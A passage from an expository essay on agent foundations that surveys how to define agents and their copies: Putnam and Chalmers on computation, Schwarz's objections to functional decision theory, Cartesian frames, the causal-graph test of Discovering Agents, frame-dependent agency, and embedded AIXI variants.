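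The same problem arises in a debate about minds, where Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton if the mapping can be chosen freely. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also be correct about what the object *would* do from other states and with other inputs, a condition that a rock does not meet. Putnam's standard resembles our fourth criterion, under which the painted stone counts as an instance of S, and Chalmers's is closer to the third. Chalmers's condition would exclude most accidental matches in the economy. It excludes neither reading of the foreign calculator, since both remain correct for every sum, but the translation reply makes it unnecessary to choose between them.

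Demski concedes that a satisfactory theory must not make the economy vary with the agent's choice, and he calls this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory. He is willing to assume that there are facts about which computation a process runs, because he thinks we need such facts anyway to say which organisms suffer. Someone who doesn't already explain the mind by computation doesn't have this reason to accept them.

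### How far the supposition reaches

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes a related criticism of the supposition itself. We have good models for supposing that a particular event happened at a particular time. Under FDT, the agent must instead suppose that a function has a different output at every time and place, and it is unclear what else would change. Suppose that FDT in fact returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent supposes that FDT returns A in the first, it is unclear whether the agent may still assume B′ in the second. If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

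Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs remain coherent under such a supposition. The agent is presumably still certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the function does *not* return A. It would then be certain of the axioms but not of what follows from them, which violates the laws of probability. Logical induction relaxes those laws for an agent that has not yet worked out the consequences, but it does not explain how an agent should suppose something it has already refuted.

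In Schwarz's example of a person deciding whether to have a child, the choice depends on whose decisions the supposition covers. Having a child would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably have had none and she would not exist, so FDT tells her to have a child. A causal decision theorist in her position would not have a child and would have a better life.

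A commenter objected that if every generation were certain to decide alike, the first ancestor would have had no such reason, and the family could not exist. Schwarz replied that he meant the father's decision would probably, but not certainly, match hers.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition offers another solution, because it ties each function node to one particular probability distribution, graph and observation. The father's beliefs were different, so his decision came from another node and she may hold it fixed. But no two people have exactly the same beliefs, so on this strict reading even psychological twins who disagree about the weather would have different nodes. A looser reading needs a criterion for which differences matter. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) considers a brother, an almost exact copy and two successive versions of a language model,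 and finds no way to answer whether changing one's own algorithm would change theirs. Defenders can reply that two people may share a small procedure for a simple problem rather than a whole mind, but nobody has shown how to identify that procedure.

### Cartesian frames

Other definitions do not start from a program and look for copies. They describe the world from outside and ask which part of it to treat as an agent. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from the payoff table. Given a set W of possible worlds, a *Cartesian frame* consists of

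- a set A of options for the agent,
- a set E of options for the environment,
- a function that assigns a world in W to every pair of an a in A and an e in E.

The frame is "Cartesian" because it separates the agent from the environment and lets the agent choose freely from A. The worlds can also be utilities. Newcomb's problem then becomes this matrix:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
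| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The function must assign a world to every pair, so this frame needs the outcomes 0 and 1,001,000, which never occur if the predictor is perfect. If we remove them from W, only one column remains:

| | The predictor forecasts correctly |
|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | 1,000 |

The contents of the box now vary with the row, so they are no longer an option of the environment. Taking both boxes is better in every column of the first frame, but taking one box is better in the second.

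Garrabrant and colleagues compare frames using *morphisms*. A morphism from one frame to another is a pair of functions, one mapping each of the first agent's options to one of the second agent's, and the other mapping each of the second environment's options back to one of the first environment's, so that the outcomes agree. For example, if a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway discovers a third road, there is a morphism from her old frame to her new one, because each old option has a counterpart with the same outcome in any given weather.

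No morphism exists between the two Newcomb frames in either direction. A morphism from the first frame to the second would have to match the second frame's single column with either the "full" or the "empty" column of the first. The "full" column contains 1,001,000 and the "empty" column contains 0, and neither number occurs in the second frame. A morphism in the other direction would have to match each option in the second frame with an option in the first that pays the same whether the box is full or empty, and the first frame has no such option. The two sides of the dispute therefore describe agents with different powers, not one agent at two levels of detail.

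The definition contains no test for whether something is an agent. A thermostat qualifies if we give it the options "heat" and "do not heat" and treat the possible weather conditions as the environment's options. A lookup table qualifies if we treat the different ways to fill it in as its options. If we hold the entries fixed, it has only one option, as does any deterministic program with fixed code and no input. A frame therefore describes what follows from treating something as free to choose, and the modeler has to decide what to treat that way.

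### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size blocks a pipe perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

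0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If we now usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has enough rounds to learn this, it will start choosing left. That change in its behavior is the evidence that it is an agent. Moving the cheese in a single round after its habits have settled would not show anything, because the mouse could not know about the move.

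Kenton and colleagues represent these experiments in a mechanised causal graph. If changing the rule for the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, an arrow runs from the first rule's node to the second's. Their algorithms build such a graph from experiments, then identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms are correct under stated assumptions, including that the experimenter has chosen the variables and can intervene on each of them.

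A thermostat alone fails the test, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a trained policy that no longer adapts. It is an agent only together with its training process, which would have produced a different policy if actions had different effects.

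This test gives the same result for a lookup table as for the thermostat. The table's entries stay the same when the world changes, although whoever filled it in might have written different ones. The test therefore also distinguishes McCarthy's two chess programs. If we changed the rules of chess and gave both programs the new rules, the one that compares moves could play differently, but the one that reads moves from a table could not.

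The test depends on what a system would do, unlike an earlier proposal by Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if citing a goal shortens the description of its behavior. Kenton and colleagues object that the description of a single yes-or-no choice is already as short as it can be, and that the rock in the pipe might count as an agent under that proposal.

Their definition does not determine which processes are instances of *the same* agent. If we change the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, the agent changes its choice, and a good predictor changes its forecast too. A graph can represent this dependence with an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the forecast. The arrow would look the same whether the predictor runs a copy of the agent, uses a shortcut or has watched the agent play many times, so the graph does not require the predictor and the agent to compute the same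 function.

### Agency relative to a frame

The result of the test also depends on which variables are in the graph, as Kenton and colleagues themselves note. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalize this. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs. They argue that each of these four properties holds only relative to a choice made by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. (This is not the same thing as a Cartesian frame, though both include a boundary.)

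Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as though that were its goal, and a rock behaves as though its goal were to roll downhill. We need some further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless. Whether a system adapts also depends on what counts as adapting. A policy that assigns an action to each input adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the function itself must change, because that function is fixed. By the second standard, neither the thermostat nor Dai's program S ever adapts.

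Parts of this argument rest on earlier theorems. Nan Jiang proved in 2019 that the best policy, among other things, can depend on where one draws the boundary between a learning program and its environment. Abel and colleagues give no formal proof of their main claim and describe their argument as purely philosophical. The argument supports MacAskill's suspicion that physics alone does not determine which part of the world is the agent. It does not show that the choice of frame is arbitrary for someone making a decision, because the payoffs may depend on one division of the world and not on another. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive usefulness as one possible standard.

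### Universal agents that predict their own actions

An agent might avoid drawing the boundary in advance by learning from experience how its actions relate to everything else. Recent formal work studies this with variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a broad class of programs can generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is dualistic because it models its perceptions as responses to its actions but does not model where those actions come from.

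*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyzes the most direct repair, which it calls joint AIXI. Joint AIXI predicts the whole history of actions and percepts with a single universal mixture of hypotheses. Each action it takes is then evidence about which hypothesis is true, so it behaves like the action-evidential agent of Everitt and colleagues.

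Researchers had generally assumed that this design would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that in one sense it does. In their example environment, every percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the percepts falls towards zero, even though they are easy to predict. The probability under AIXI's ordinary mixture always stays above some positive number.

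They also prove that the universal mixture learns any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions the agent takes, if its probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, these probabilities can add up to less than 1 because the mixture leaves some probability for the history ending. Whether the result extends to environments that involve chance is an open question.

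Wyeth and Hutter's negative result proves a weakness in joint AIXI's predictions when an adversary chooses the actions, but it does not prove that the agent makes bad decisions. No computer program could generate the harmful sequence of actions, and joint AIXI chooses its own actions, so it may never produce that sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether the agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

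Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so the true history, which includes its actions, may lie outside its own model. A construction from 2015 removes this mismatch with a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. An agent with such an oracle belongs to the class of things it can model. Computable approximations to one such oracle exist, but the agent still needs unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this approach with a universal mixture over joint behaviors of agent and environment, which is meant to include the true one.

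Agents of this kind don't need a list of their copies. If a copy's output appears in their percepts, they can learn that their own actions predict it, whatever programming language the copy is written in. But they would learn the same thing about a gene that had always matched their choices, and Yudkowsky and Soares introduced subjunctive dependence to distinguish these two cases.
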